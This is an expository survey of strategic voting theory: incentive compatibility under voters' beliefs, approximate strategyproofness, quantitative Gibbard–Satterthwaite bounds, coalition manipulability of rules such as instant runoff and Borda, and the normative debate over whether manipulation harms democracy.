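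With two options, some rules make honesty the best choice under a voter's beliefs without being strategyproof, though they are not useful rules. Mishra gives one for three voters that elects a unanimous favourite and otherwise elects the option with fewer votes. Suppose voter 1 prefers a and thinks the other two will support a with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. If voter 1 votes for a, it wins when the other two agree with each other, which has a probability of 54%, compared with a 46% chance of a winning if voter 1 votes for b. Honesty is better on average, although a voter who knew that the others disagreed would lie. Mishra proves that if a rule must also keep electing a winner that rises on a ballot, it can be truthful for generic beliefs only if it is strategyproof. This holds for single-peaked preferences too.

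Lottery rules are slightly less restricted. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* finds that, with two voters and a generic belief, some rules other than random ballot are efficient, treat the voters alike and satisfy this form of incentive compatibility.

The theorem also assumes independence: a voter can learn nothing about other voters' rankings from their own. Real voters may well expect others to have similar rankings. If voter 2 in the example always thinks voter 3 is more likely to share their favourite than to favour any other option, naming b instead of a only raises c's chance of winning, so voter 2 does best by voting honestly.

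### Beliefs about one population

Generic beliefs require voters to differ from one another in advance. In a large election, it is more natural for a voter to treat the other ballots as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution of rankings.

Andrew McLennan proved in 2011 that if honesty must be best for every i.i.d. belief about the other voters, and there are at least three options, random ballot is the only efficient rule that treats all voters alike. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, asked whether allowing very rare inefficiency would permit other rules. They replaced efficiency with a much weaker condition, which requires only that for each option there is one profile at which everyone ranks it first and it wins with probability at least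 1 − ε. The rule must still be close to random ballot. At every profile, each option's chance of winning differs from its share of first places by at most a constant times ε, and the constant does not grow with the number of voters.

Vague beliefs about a population constrain a rule as much as exact knowledge of the ballots because the chance that a third option wins is a polynomial in the probabilities of the different rankings. As in Mishra's argument, this chance must stay the same when a voter swaps two neighbouring options, and here that must hold for every belief. The polynomials before and after the swap must therefore have the same coefficients. If the rule treats voters alike, each coefficient belongs to one tally of the other ballots, so the swap can't affect the third option's chance at any tally.

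### Accepting a small gain

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, allow voters a small gain from lying. They scale utilities to between 0 and 1 and call a rule ε-strategyproof if no lie raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, whatever the other ballots are. They argue that a voter may not bother to lie for a tiny gain if lying is unpleasant or a good lie is hard to find.

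Allowing voters to gain up to ε by lying doesn't help deterministic rules. If a voter can change the winner from x to a preferred option y by lying, a voter with the same ranking could value y at almost 1 and x at almost 0, and so gain almost 1. But Birrell and Pass showed that one can turn any rule into an ε-strategyproof lottery rule close to the original. For each option, let d be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the original rule to elect it. The new rule gives each option a chance proportional to 1 − ξd, or no chance if this is negative, where ξ = ε/(k(k + 1 + ε)) and k is the number of options. One voter can change d by at most 1, so no single ballot changes the chances much.

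With three options, 100 million voters and ε = 0.001, the winner could always have won under the original rule if at most 12,500 ballots had been different. Larger leads are therefore safe, but closer elections become uncertain. If the runner-up is 3,000 ballots short and the third option is far behind, the runner-up wins about 43% of the time. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because any rule that is not dictatorial has profiles at which one ballot changes the winner, and a lottery that nearly always matched the original rule would have to change almost completely when that ballot changed.

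Coalitions are harder to stop because the required margin grows with the square of their size. To keep the total gain of ten voters below 0.001, the rule needs a margin of about 1.2 million ballots. For a hundred voters it needs 120 million, more than the whole electorate.

Birrell and Pass also concluded that if ε is below 1/(nk³), with n voters, only Gibbard's mixtures remain. Their proof adds a small chance of using a "punishing" rule, which draws a voter and gives options lower on that voter's ballot a smaller chance of winning. If a voter's utilities are evenly spaced, lying then loses the voter enough utility to cancel a gain of ε, but a voter who is almost indifferent between two options loses almost nothing by swapping them. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) cites the result only for gains that shrink faster than 1/n².

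ε-strategyproofness limits what a voter can gain by misreporting, even if the voter knows every other ballot. In 2011 the economist Gabriel Carroll instead measured a rule's incentives by the largest gain a voter could expect from misreporting, if the voter believes the other ballots are drawn independently from the same distribution. Leung and colleagues give an example for plurality in which a voter ranks c, a, b and thinks each other voter is equally likely to rank a, b, c or b, a, c. Option c cannot win, so the voter should vote for a. With 9,999 other voters and ties broken alphabetically, this vote changes the result only if a is one vote behind b, which has a probability of about 0.8%. With 999,999 other voters, the probability is about 0.08%.

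Plurality's largest gain from strategic voting is thus at least on the order of 1/√n. Leung and colleagues report that Carroll showed an impossibility like McLennan's for rules without chance when the gains shrink faster than 1/n<sup>3/2</sup>. For 10,000 voters, the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, so Carroll's result does not rule out rules with much weaker incentives to vote strategically than plurality.

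### Beliefs in round numbers

Leung and colleagues found rules that do far better for beliefs they call coarse, in which every probability is a multiple of some fixed step, such as 2 percentage points. They justify this limit by arguing that people judge probabilities in rough categories, and that beliefs formed by counting a sample come in steps anyway.

One of their rules is repeated plurality elimination. It counts first choices and eliminates every option that trails the leader by more than a margin, which for a million voters could be 10,000 votes. It then recounts the ballots among the remaining options and repeats the process until it can't eliminate any more. A plurality vote decides among the options left.

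In the earlier example, the rule eliminates c at once and counts the honest ballot c, a, b for a, so the voter gains nothing by abandoning c. The gap between a and b has a standard deviation of about 1,000 votes, so it will almost never exceed the margin. More generally, if beliefs come in steps of 2 percentage points, a voter expects any two options to be either exactly level or at least 20,000 votes apart. The voter is then almost certain which options will survive, however they vote. They also expect the survivors to be equally popular, so their best choice is to vote for the one they prefer.

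The remaining gain from lying shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, once there are enough voters for the size of the step. Leung and colleagues eliminate it by using the punishing rule with a tiny probability. To do this, they must assume that utilities are coarse too, so that no voter is nearly indifferent between two options. The resulting rule can elect an option when everyone prefers another, with a probability on the order of 2<sup>−100</sup> in large elections. Honesty is also best for a voter who is unsure which of several coarse beliefs is right, since it is best under each of them.

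Leung and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why people do not misreport more often, since a variant of their rule resembles instant-runoff voting. The result depends heavily on the size of the steps. Suppose a voter in an electorate of a million expects a, b and c to get 33.6%, 33.4% and 33.0% of first choices. All three will probably survive, but c will almost certainly lose the final count, so a supporter of c can still gain a little by switching. With the margin used here, steps of 1 percentage point require more than a million voters. The rules also have a defect found in instant runoff: moving an option up a ballot can make it lose.

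### Gains that vanish in a crowd

The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a criterion for procedures with many participants, called strategyproofness in the large. Their *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (2017) defines it formally. A procedure meets the criterion if, for any i.i.d. belief that gives every kind of participant some chance of appearing and any ε above zero, there is a number of participants beyond which no one can gain more than ε by lying.

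The criterion works well for dividing up goods. The Boston mechanism for assigning school places, for example, fails it. Under this mechanism, each school first admits students who list it first, using a lottery if there are too many. Suppose schools A and B each have places for a sixth of the students, and two thirds of the students prefer A. If everyone else is honest, a student has a 1/4 chance of getting into A by listing it first, or a 1/2 chance of getting into B by listing that first. A student who prefers A but likes B more than half as much does better by listing B first, however many students there are.

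Plurality and the Borda count meet the criterion, as does any other rule under which the chance that one ballot changes the result falls towards zero as the electorate grows. But by the same reasoning, a voter also loses almost nothing by filling in a ballot at random. A student's own form always affects that student's place, whereas no single ballot has much effect in a large election. The criterion is therefore of little use for judging which voting rules encourage honesty.

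For someone who is voting anyway, even a small gain from lying may outweigh the drawbacks of lying. Suppose electing a instead of b is worth $1,000 to the supporter of c in the plurality example. Switching to a is then worth about $8 with 10,000 voters and 80 cents with a million. Marking a different name takes no extra time, and an honest vote for c achieves nothing, so 80 cents may be enough unless the voter dislikes voting insincerely.

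### Lies that cannot backfire

Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025), in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, consider a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots except who will win if the voter is honest. A lie succeeds if it makes the result better for the voter under some ballots that fit this information and worse under none. If lying carries no penalty, the voter needs to know only that the lie cannot do harm, not how large the gain is. The paper allows ties and compares sets of winners by Kelly's rule, under which every new winner must be at least as good as every old one.

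Suppose a voter ranks a, b, c, d and learns that c will be the sole winner of a plurality election. Voting for b instead of a gives only b an extra vote, so c still wins, b and c tie, or b wins. None of these outcomes is worse for the voter than c winning alone, and the voter needs no polls or probabilities to know this. Berzi and colleagues prove that a safe lie of this kind exists, in some situation, under every points rule that values first place above second, if there are at least three options and four voters. Under the Borda count, two voters are enough. Under plurality, no such lie exists with two or three voters.

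The veto rule counts only last places, so swapping the top two options on a ballot has no effect. A lie matters only if it puts another option last, which helps the voter's true last choice. With four or more options, such a lie is never safe for a voter who knows only the winners, although a voter who knows all the ballots can gain by lying if there are enough voters.

With three options, whether a voter can safely misreport a ranking depends on the number of voters. Suppose a voter ranks a, b, c and learns that a and b will tie. With five voters, c must have at least three last places and a and b at most one each, so the voter can safely put b last and make a win alone. With four voters, a and b may have one last place each and c two, in which case putting b last would produce a tie between a and c.

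The protection also depends on how voters compare ties. Under Fishburn's less cautious comparison, a voter who learns that every option except their last choice will tie can often gain by ranking their second-to-last choice last, which removes it from the tie. This is safe unless the number of other voters is a multiple of the number of options.

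## How often a voting rule can be manipulated, from 2008

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a rule has at least one manipulable profile, meaning one where some voter could gain by lying. With 100 voters and four options, there are 24<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>138</sup>, profiles. If lying helped a voter in only a handful of them, strategic voting would hardly matter.

Some rules without a dictator are that safe. Take a dictatorship with 100 voters and four options, and change the winner at a single profile from voter 1's favourite, a, to b. Voter 1 can gain at that profile by submitting a different ballot with a on top. Any other voter can gain only if they prefer b to a and changing their own ballot would produce that profile, so at most 1,189 profiles are manipulable. But this rule differs from a dictatorship at only one profile, so the interesting question is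 whether a rule that differs more can be nearly as safe.

### Random profiles and distance

Answering this question requires a way to count profiles and a way to measure how different two rules are. In a random profile, each voter's ranking is drawn independently and all rankings are equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture. The share of manipulable profiles is then the probability that a random profile is manipulable.

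The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different options. A rule's distance from strategyproofness, written ε, is its distance from the nearest strategyproof rule. For the altered dictatorship, ε is at most 10<sup>−138</sup>. For plurality with four options and many voters, ε is about one half. Each option wins at about a quarter of the profiles, so leaving only two possible winners requires changing the winner at about half of them, and producing a dictatorship requires changing it at about three quarters.

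### Three lower bounds

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan presented a preliminary version of the first general result in 2008, and Nathan Keller later joined them. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers a random voter who replaces their ballot in a random profile with another random ballot. With three options, this change benefits the voter with probability at least Cε<sup>6</sup>/n, where n is the number of voters and C is a fixed number. If the rule treats all options alike, the bound improves to C′ε<sup>2</sup>/n. Friedgut and colleagues call their value of C "extremely low", but C′ is reasonable.

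Their proof is an approximate version of Gibbard's derivation from Arrow's theorem. If lying rarely benefits a voter, the choice between a and b depends little on where voters rank c. One can then build pairwise comparisons that satisfy Arrow's independence condition and rarely form a cycle. Approximate versions of Arrow's theorem show that such comparisons are close to either a dictatorship or a rule that always puts the same option at the top or the bottom.

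Friedgut and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound holds for any number of options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved it for rules that treat the options alike when there are four or more. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, then proved it for all rules. The table gives the smallest possible share of manipulable profiles with m options.

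| Result | Options | Rules covered | Share of manipulable profiles is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | all | Cε<sup>6</sup>/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | those that treat options alike | C′ε<sup>2</sup>/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | those that treat options alike | ε<sup>2</sup>/(10<sup>4</sup>n<sup>3</sup>m<sup>30</sup>) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | all | ε<sup>15</sup>/(10<sup>39</sup>n<sup>67</sup>m<sup>166</sup>) |

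Extending the result to all rules matters because most elections treat voters alike, and a rule that does this often has to favour some options when it breaks ties. Mossel and Rácz also point to candidates who stay on the ballot although they cannot take office. For example, a dead man received 828 votes for the New York State Senate in 2010.

### Why borders between winners must meet

The proofs for four or more options are geometric. They represent each profile as a point and join two points if a single voter can turn one profile into the other by changing their ballot. The rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. A lie can help a voter only if it changes the winner, so every manipulable profile lies on a border between two regions.

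These borders must be long. Suppose a wins at half of all profiles. Draw two random profiles, and turn the first into the second by replacing one ballot at a time. With probability 1/2, a wins at exactly one of the two, so some step crosses the border of a's region. There are n steps, one for each voter, so replacing a random voter's ballot with a random one crosses this border with probability at least 1/(2n).

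Isaksson and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that a rule at distance ε has two long borders that involve different voters and, between them, at least three options. For example, there may be many profiles where voter 1 can change the winner from a to b, and many where voter 2 can change it from a to c.

If these two borders meet, both things are true at one profile. Fixing everyone else's ballots then leaves a rule for two voters with at least three possible winners. Neither voter is a dictator, since the other can change the result. By the original theorem, some profile that differs from this one in at most those two ballots must be manipulable. With four options, at most 24<sup>2</sup> = 576 meeting points can lead to the same manipulable profile, so manipulable profiles are common if the borders meet often.

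On a flat map, region a could be a strip with b on one side and c on the other, so that its two borders never meet. The hard part of the proof is showing that the space of profiles does not allow this layout unless manipulable profiles are common anyway.

Isaksson and colleagues take a border between a and b and another between c and d, and connect every point on the first to every point on the second with a path. Each path follows one border and then switches to the other, and at least three options can win near the switch. Only a limited number of paths can switch near any one place, so there must be many such places.

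Mossel and Rácz instead group the profiles by how each voter orders a and b. In one case, nearly every profile in many of these groups lies on the a–b border, and the same is true of the a–c border when they group profiles by how each voter orders a and c. Whether a profile belongs to such a group depends only on how the voters order those two options. A result from probability theory then shows that many profiles belong to both kinds of group, so the two borders meet often. In the other case, the border covers only part of many groups, and Mossel and Rácz look for manipulable profiles where the border stops. This requires a version of the theorem for a single voter, which says that the voter can often gain by lying unless the rule is close to picking their favourite from a fixed list. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives the one-voter proof first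 because the proof for many voters is similar.

### How little the bound guarantees

With 100 voters, four options and a distance of 0.1, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is about 10<sup>−288</sup>. The original theorem is stronger here, because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 10<sup>138</sup>, a share of 10<sup>−138</sup>. Mossel and Rácz's bound becomes stronger at about 230 voters. With 100 voters, the bound of Isaksson and colleagues is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, or 10<sup>108</sup> profiles.

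Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best constants, and they doubt that their methods could give tight bounds. But their lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles limits how fast that share can shrink. Doubling the number of voters divides the bound by 2<sup>67</sup>, but it squares the number of profiles. So if a rule stays at a fixed distance from strategyproofness as the electorate grows, its manipulable profiles cannot become exponentially rare. The chance of finding a manipulation by shuffling four neighbouring options on a random voter's ballot cannot become exponentially small either, which weakens the case for computational hardness as a general defence.

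Friedgut and colleagues note that all these theorems are limited because real votes are not uniformly random. No such theorem could hold for every distribution, since a distribution might produce only profiles where nobody can gain. They add that the theorems would still hold if only a few voters could manipulate.

### One voter in a large electorate

Under plurality, the share of manipulable profiles is far above these bounds. A voter can gain by lying only if the two leading options are tied or one vote apart. In a random profile, the gap between two options is typically on the order of √n votes, so the chance that the leaders are within one vote of each other falls in proportion to 1/√n. With four options and alphabetical tie-breaking, about 20% of random profiles are manipulable with 100 voters, 2% with 10,000 and 0.2% with a million.

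Any general theorem must therefore allow for some decline. This decline also makes manipulation by a single voter a minor concern in a national election, even though the number of manipulable profiles is enormous.

### The square-root threshold for coalitions

A coalition can overcome a larger gap than a single voter can. Under plurality, in a random profile with a million voters and four options, the gap between two options' vote totals has a standard deviation of about 700 votes. A coalition of 20 people can rarely change the result, while a coalition of 20,000 nearly always can.

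Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied rules that give points for each place on a ballot. They proved that, under certain conditions on how votes are distributed, a coalition's power depends on whether it grows faster or slower than √n, where n is the number of voters. If it grows more slowly, the chance that it can change the result falls to zero as the electorate grows. If it grows faster, the chance that it can elect any option it chooses approaches one. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this result to almost all common rules.

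Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of c√n voters, which fall between these cases. They proved that the chance of success rises smoothly with c and lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive c, so there is no critical size at which a coalition suddenly becomes powerful. Walsh had seen the same pattern in experiments with the single transferable vote, where a coalition of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The formula of Mossel and colleagues gives a much looser guarantee. For three options and random rankings, it ensures a 90% chance of success only for a coalition of about 390√n voters, or 390,000 in an electorate of a million.

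These results assume that voters' rankings are independent draws from one distribution, and that every option has at least some fixed positive chance of winning, however large the electorate is. Most real elections violate the second assumption. Suppose each of a million voters prefers a to b with probability 51%. Option a will lead by about 20,000 votes, give or take 1,000, so b has almost no chance under honest voting. The lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, and so does the coalition needed to overturn it.

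The theorems also include coalitions whose members vote as instructed, even if they dislike the option they are helping. In practice, a coalition has to consist of people who prefer the new winner.

### Why some rules resist coalitions

François Durand calls a profile coalitionally manipulable if some voters who all prefer another option to the winner could elect it by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. Under impartial culture, where each voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random, about half the voters prefer any given option to the winner. In a large electorate, that is enough voters to manipulate many rules at almost every profile, so the model cannot be used to tell which of these rules is harder to manipulate.

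Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, uses a model in which each voter holds the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise holds a random ranking. This gives an advantage to the first option in the reference ranking, x, which wins under honest voting in a large electorate.

Under plurality, x gets θ + (1 − θ)/m of the votes. A share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer another option y to x, and they can elect y if they outnumber x's supporters. With four options, this happens when θ is below 20%. As the electorate grows, the chance that a profile is manipulable approaches one below this threshold and zero above it.

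Under instant runoff (the single transferable vote for one seat), the threshold is zero. To elect y, a coalition must get x eliminated while y is still in the race. But the ballots of people who prefer y to x never count towards x while y remains, so changing them cannot take votes from x. If k options remain, x has a share of θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above the average of 1/k, so x cannot be last and is never eliminated.

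Maximin, which elects the option with the most supporters in its worst pairwise vote, lies in between. Suppose everyone who prefers y to x also ranks x below a third option, z. Then, against z, x keeps only the voters who honestly prefer it to both y and z, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. The share who prefer y to x is (1 − θ)/2, which is larger if θ is below 1/7.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calculates thresholds for nearly all standard rules that use rankings. In the table, a lower figure means a smaller advantage for the leading option is enough to protect the result.

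| Rule | 3 options | 5 options | 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round election | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Maximin | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Nanson's rule | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black's rule | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Veto rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model is too simple to describe real voters, so Durand used two collections of real data. One contains 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users, and the other contains ballots from 162 American elections, collected by FairVote. He broke ties and completed partial rankings at random, several times for each set of ratings or ballots. This produced 11,215 profiles from the Netflix data and 10,044 from the elections, each with 3 to 11 options.

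Instant runoff resisted every coalition in 95.9% of the Netflix profiles and 96.3% of the election profiles. In 94% of the Netflix profiles and 96% of the election profiles, some option had an above-average share of first places in every group of options that included it. This property protects x in the model. James Green-Armytage, Nicolaus Tideman and Rafael Cosman, among others, had earlier found instant runoff unusually resistant but offered little explanation.

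The order of the other rules also matched the theory closely in both collections, although on average coalitions could succeed much less often in the election data. The main exceptions to the predicted order were Bucklin's rule, which elects the option with the best median rank, and Coombs's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the most last places. The theory predicts that the two-round election becomes more vulnerable than maximin above nine options, and in the Netflix data it did so between seven and eight.

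If a group rejects instant runoff because moving an option up a ballot can make it lose, Durand's ranking supports choosing maximin or a similar pairwise rule.

These rates overstate the practical danger. A coalition may need to include nearly half the electorate, know all the other ballots, and face opponents who do not respond. The election data come from instant-runoff elections with partial ballots, so the rankings Durand treats as honest may include some strategic votes and many rankings completed at random.

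### How much one lie is worth

The Borda count ranks much better under a worst-case measure. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) compares the benefit of lying with that of casting extra honest votes. Suppose that, under plurality, a voter's favourite has no other support and 10,000 other voters are split evenly between two rivals. The voter can decide the election by switching to one of the rivals, but would need about 5,000 extra honest votes to elect their favourite.

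Under the Borda count with m options, one voter's lie can improve a preferred option's score relative to another's by at most m − 2 points, and each extra honest ballot improves it by at least one. So m − 2 extra honest ballots always do at least as well as the lie, however many people vote. The 2026 paper proves that no rule that treats all voters alike and lets every option win can guarantee this with fewer extra ballots. Lies by coalitions still often succeed under the Borda count. Instant runoff does well in Durand's comparison because coalitions rarely have such opportunities, but the comparison does not measure how much they gain when they do.

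### What an uncertain voter can expect to gain

Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki measured how often individual voters could gain by voting strategically, and by how much. They used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents, as they explain in JOP Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*. For each respondent, they calculated the expected gain from casting the best possible ballot instead of an honest one, under various assumptions about how well voters can predict the result and how many others vote strategically.

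When voters had fairly precise beliefs and few others voted strategically, the average gain was about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The gap widened when beliefs were vaguer and strategic voting was more common.

However, when voters had precise beliefs about the likely result and everyone else was honest, a larger proportion of voters could gain by lying under instant runoff than under plurality, although each gained less. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C. A and B are equally likely to face C in the final round, but only B would beat C. Ranking B first can then prevent C from winning. Such opportunities tend to disappear when voters know less about the likely result or when other people also vote strategically, partly because a voter has to predict both who will reach the final and who will win it.

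*The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote* reports simulations in which a single vote was about as likely to be decisive under instant runoff as under plurality, and suggests that the two systems may offer similar opportunities for strategic voting. But a decisive vote can also be honest. Under plurality, a supporter of a hopeless candidate must vote for someone else to influence the contest between the leaders. Under instant runoff, an honest ballot often influences that contest once the voter's favourite is eliminated. Similar chances of casting a decisive vote are therefore compatible with Eggers and Nowacki's finding that voters gain much less from lying under instant runoff.

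## The debate over whether manipulation does harm

A voter who gains by lying does not necessarily make the group worse off. In the first Borda count example, one voter's lie elected the option that beats both others in pairwise votes. Most research on strategic voting still treats it as a defect, usually without arguing the point. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) finds only two arguments behind this attitude and rejects both. The older one, expressed in Borda's remark about honest men, is that manipulation is dishonest. The other comes from Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis, which gives five reasons why strategic voting makes decisions less fair, more costly or harder to understand.

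### Whether a strategic vote is a lie

In the 2000 US presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore because they thought Nader could not win and they wanted to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees compare these voters to someone who buys beer because they cannot afford champagne, which nobody would call insincere. They call a strategic vote sincere if the voter ranks an option first in order to elect it, and insincere if the voter supports one option in order to elect another.

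One example of insincere voting uses a rule that elects a unless some other option has more first places than each of its rivals. Four voters have the rankings bca, abc, cab and cba, so c wins with two first places. The second voter can elect a, their true favourite, by reporting b as their favourite instead, because b and c then tie.

Plurality never requires this kind of vote. A vote for an option helps only that option, so a coalition that can elect y can always do so by voting for y. Dowding and van Hees proved that a rule never requires such a vote exactly when a winning option still wins after some voters move it to the top of their ballots, however they rearrange the rest. The Borda count fails this test. In the five-voter example, the voter who lied already ranked a first, and could get it elected only by pretending to prefer c to b.

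Dowding and van Hees conclude that anyone who cares only about sincerity has a strong argument for plurality. But Eggers and Nowacki found that plurality gives voters much stronger reasons to vote strategically than instant runoff does. A vote for Gore may also be sincere in Dowding and van Hees's sense and still hide the voter's preference for Nader.

### Votes that count unequally

Satterthwaite objects in his thesis that strategic voting rewards skill. Everyone has one vote under plurality, but a voter who knows how others will vote can use it better. Suppose 44 voters like a best, 40 like b best and 16 like d best. Half of d's supporters prefer a to b, and the other half prefer b to a. If only those who prefer b realize that d will lose and vote for b instead, b beats a by 48 votes to 44, even though 52 of the 100 voters prefer a to b.

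| Who abandons d for their second choice | a | b | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 40 | 16 | a |
| All 16 supporters of d | 52 | 48 | 0 | a |
| Only the eight who prefer b to a | 44 | 48 | 8 | b |

Voters have the same preferences in every row. If nobody votes strategically, or if all of d's supporters do, a wins, and a loses only if the people who prefer b understand the situation better than those who prefer a.

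Dowding and van Hees accept that knowledgeable voters gain an advantage, but they blame unequal information, not the voting rule. They even count the advantage in favour of manipulable rules, because people who vote strategically must understand the rule, know their own full ranking and have a general idea of what others want, and it is good for a democracy if its citizens know these things.

However, voters have little incentive to learn in a large election. In the earlier plurality example with a million voters, a well-chosen switch was worth only about 80 cents. Few people would study the polls for that, so the advantage probably goes to those who already follow politics.

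Dowding and van Hees also consider the complaint that Nader's supporters had two candidates to choose from while Gore's and Bush's supporters had only one. They reply that each of Nader's supporters still had one vote, and that equality does not require people to cast it for their favourite. This reply does not answer the complaint about skill, because both halves of d's supporters in the table have the same opportunity but only one half uses it.

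### Lost information and wasted effort

When all of d's supporters switch, d gets no votes, and the result doesn't show that 16% of voters liked it best. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* points out that this also makes it harder to identify good options at the next election. Satterthwaite made a similar point about politicians. If a representative votes for a bill they dislike to defeat a worse one, constituents cannot learn the representative's real views from the voting record.

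Dowding and van Hees think constituents mainly want to know how their representatives vote, and can judge the reasons from speeches and other evidence. They also respond to the worry that voters will hide their preferences to mislead others, arguing that people can do this even when the voting rule is strategyproof. In a close race between two candidates, one candidate's supporters can pretend that the other is sure to win, so that some of the other candidate's voters stay at home. They are right that a strategyproof rule would not end deception, but manipulable rules may still encourage more of it.

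In the first two rows of the table, 16 people work out how to vote strategically and the result stays the same. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls this kind of wasted effort a tragedy of the commons, because the voters would all gain by agreeing not to bother, but each does better by making the effort. Dowding and van Hees answer that finding out what others want, compromising and forming alliances are valuable parts of politics. Their argument is more convincing for a committee, whose members can talk to one another, than for a national election, where a strategic voter mostly needs to know which two candidates are ahead.

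Economists also have a general argument that a group can avoid this waste. By the revelation principle, if strategic participants reach a good outcome under some procedure, another procedure reaches the same outcome by collecting people's preferences and choosing their strategies for them, like the agents in Gibbard's proof about game forms. Each person then does best on average by being honest, given their beliefs about the others. The principle assumes that people can always work out their best strategy. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* cites work showing that, if they cannot, some procedures that reward lying do better than any that rewards honesty.

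### Riker's argument that results lack meaning

The political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), where he argued against the view that elections reveal the will of the people. Dowding and van Hees separate his argument into two steps. The first is that different rules can elect different options from the same preferences, and by Arrow's theorem no independent standard determines which rule is right. One could still define the will of the people as whatever the community's chosen rule produces. Riker's second step is that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, people can manipulate any such rule, so nobody can be sure that a result reflects the voters' real preferences. He concluded that all results are arbitrary.

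Riker did not think manipulation was always bad. He also wrote about politicians who use it to reshape political conflicts, sometimes to the public's benefit.

The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that manipulation is rare in politics and that it is possible to find out what people really wanted. For many of the historical votes that Riker and others had called manipulated, he reconstructed legislators' preferences from voting records, speeches, letters and contemporary reports.

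Mackie's reply weakens the second step because the theorem shows only that manipulation is possible. How far to trust a result depends on how many people voted strategically and how close the result was. If at most 5% of voters in a plurality election voted strategically, they changed the gap between any two candidates by at most 10 percentage points, so a candidate who won by more than that would also have won if everyone had voted honestly.

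Reconstructing preferences is harder when millions of people vote in secret, because researchers must rely on surveys. Mackie's points about manipulation also do not affect Riker's first step, because in the five-voter example plurality elects a and the Borda count elects b even though everyone votes honestly.

### A divided majority

Strategic voting can also prevent a majority from losing. Suppose 60 of 100 voters like a and b much better than c, but split evenly over which of the two is better. The other 40 like c best and do not care whether a or b wins. Under plurality, if everyone votes sincerely, c wins with 40 votes to 30 each for a and b. If the 60 all vote for a, or all vote for b, that candidate wins.

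| How the 60 vote | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 30 | 30 | 40 | c |
| All for a | 60 | 0 | 40 | a |
| All for b | 0 | 60 | 40 | b |

Honest voting elects c, although 60 voters prefer both a and b to c. If 31 of the 60 preferred a to b and the other 29 preferred b, then a would be the pairwise majority winner. Honest voters would still elect c, while strategic voters could elect a. This is the most favourable case for strategic voting, and Pliny's debate may have been a real example.

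But no single voter can improve the result in any of the three rows. When everyone votes honestly, c leads by ten votes, so at least ten of b's supporters would have to move to a together. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) defines a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their beliefs about which candidates are in contention, and the result matches those beliefs. All three rows fit this definition. In the first, a and b are tied, so a close race between a and c is as likely as one between b and c, and each voter does best by voting for their favourite. In the second, everyone expects the contest to be between a and c, so a vote for b seems wasted, and b gets none.

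Beliefs of this kind can also shut out an option that most voters like. Suppose 70 of the 100 voters like a newcomer, d, better than a, b and c. If everyone expects the contest to be between a and c, they may all vote for a or c, leaving d with no votes. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* notes that this can happen even if all the voters know that d is popular, as long as they do not know that others know it too. Myerson (1999) compares this effect, which may protect established parties that abuse their power, to a barrier that keeps new firms out of a market.

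Some of the equilibria are less stable than others. If a poll shows b slightly behind a, b's supporters have a reason to switch. As they switch, b falls further behind and the rest have a stronger reason to follow. Myerson therefore calls equilibria with two nearly tied losers unstable, though he says his argument is informal. On this account, the majority should usually move away from the equilibrium in the first row, but which of its two options it settles on may depend on an early poll rather than on which one more people prefer.

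Myatt (2004), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, doubts that such a bandwagon would draw in every voter, because voters see different polls and talk to different people. When their information differs in this way, a voter has less reason to switch the more they expect others to do so. Suppose a voter who prefers b has heard that a is more popular. If the other voters stick to their favourites, a or b can catch c only if it is far more popular than the other. What the voter has heard then makes a much likelier than b to be in a close race with c, which is a good reason to switch to a. If the others respond strongly to what they have heard, even a small difference in popularity could bring either a or b level with c, so the voter can be less sure that others are moving towards a rather than b.

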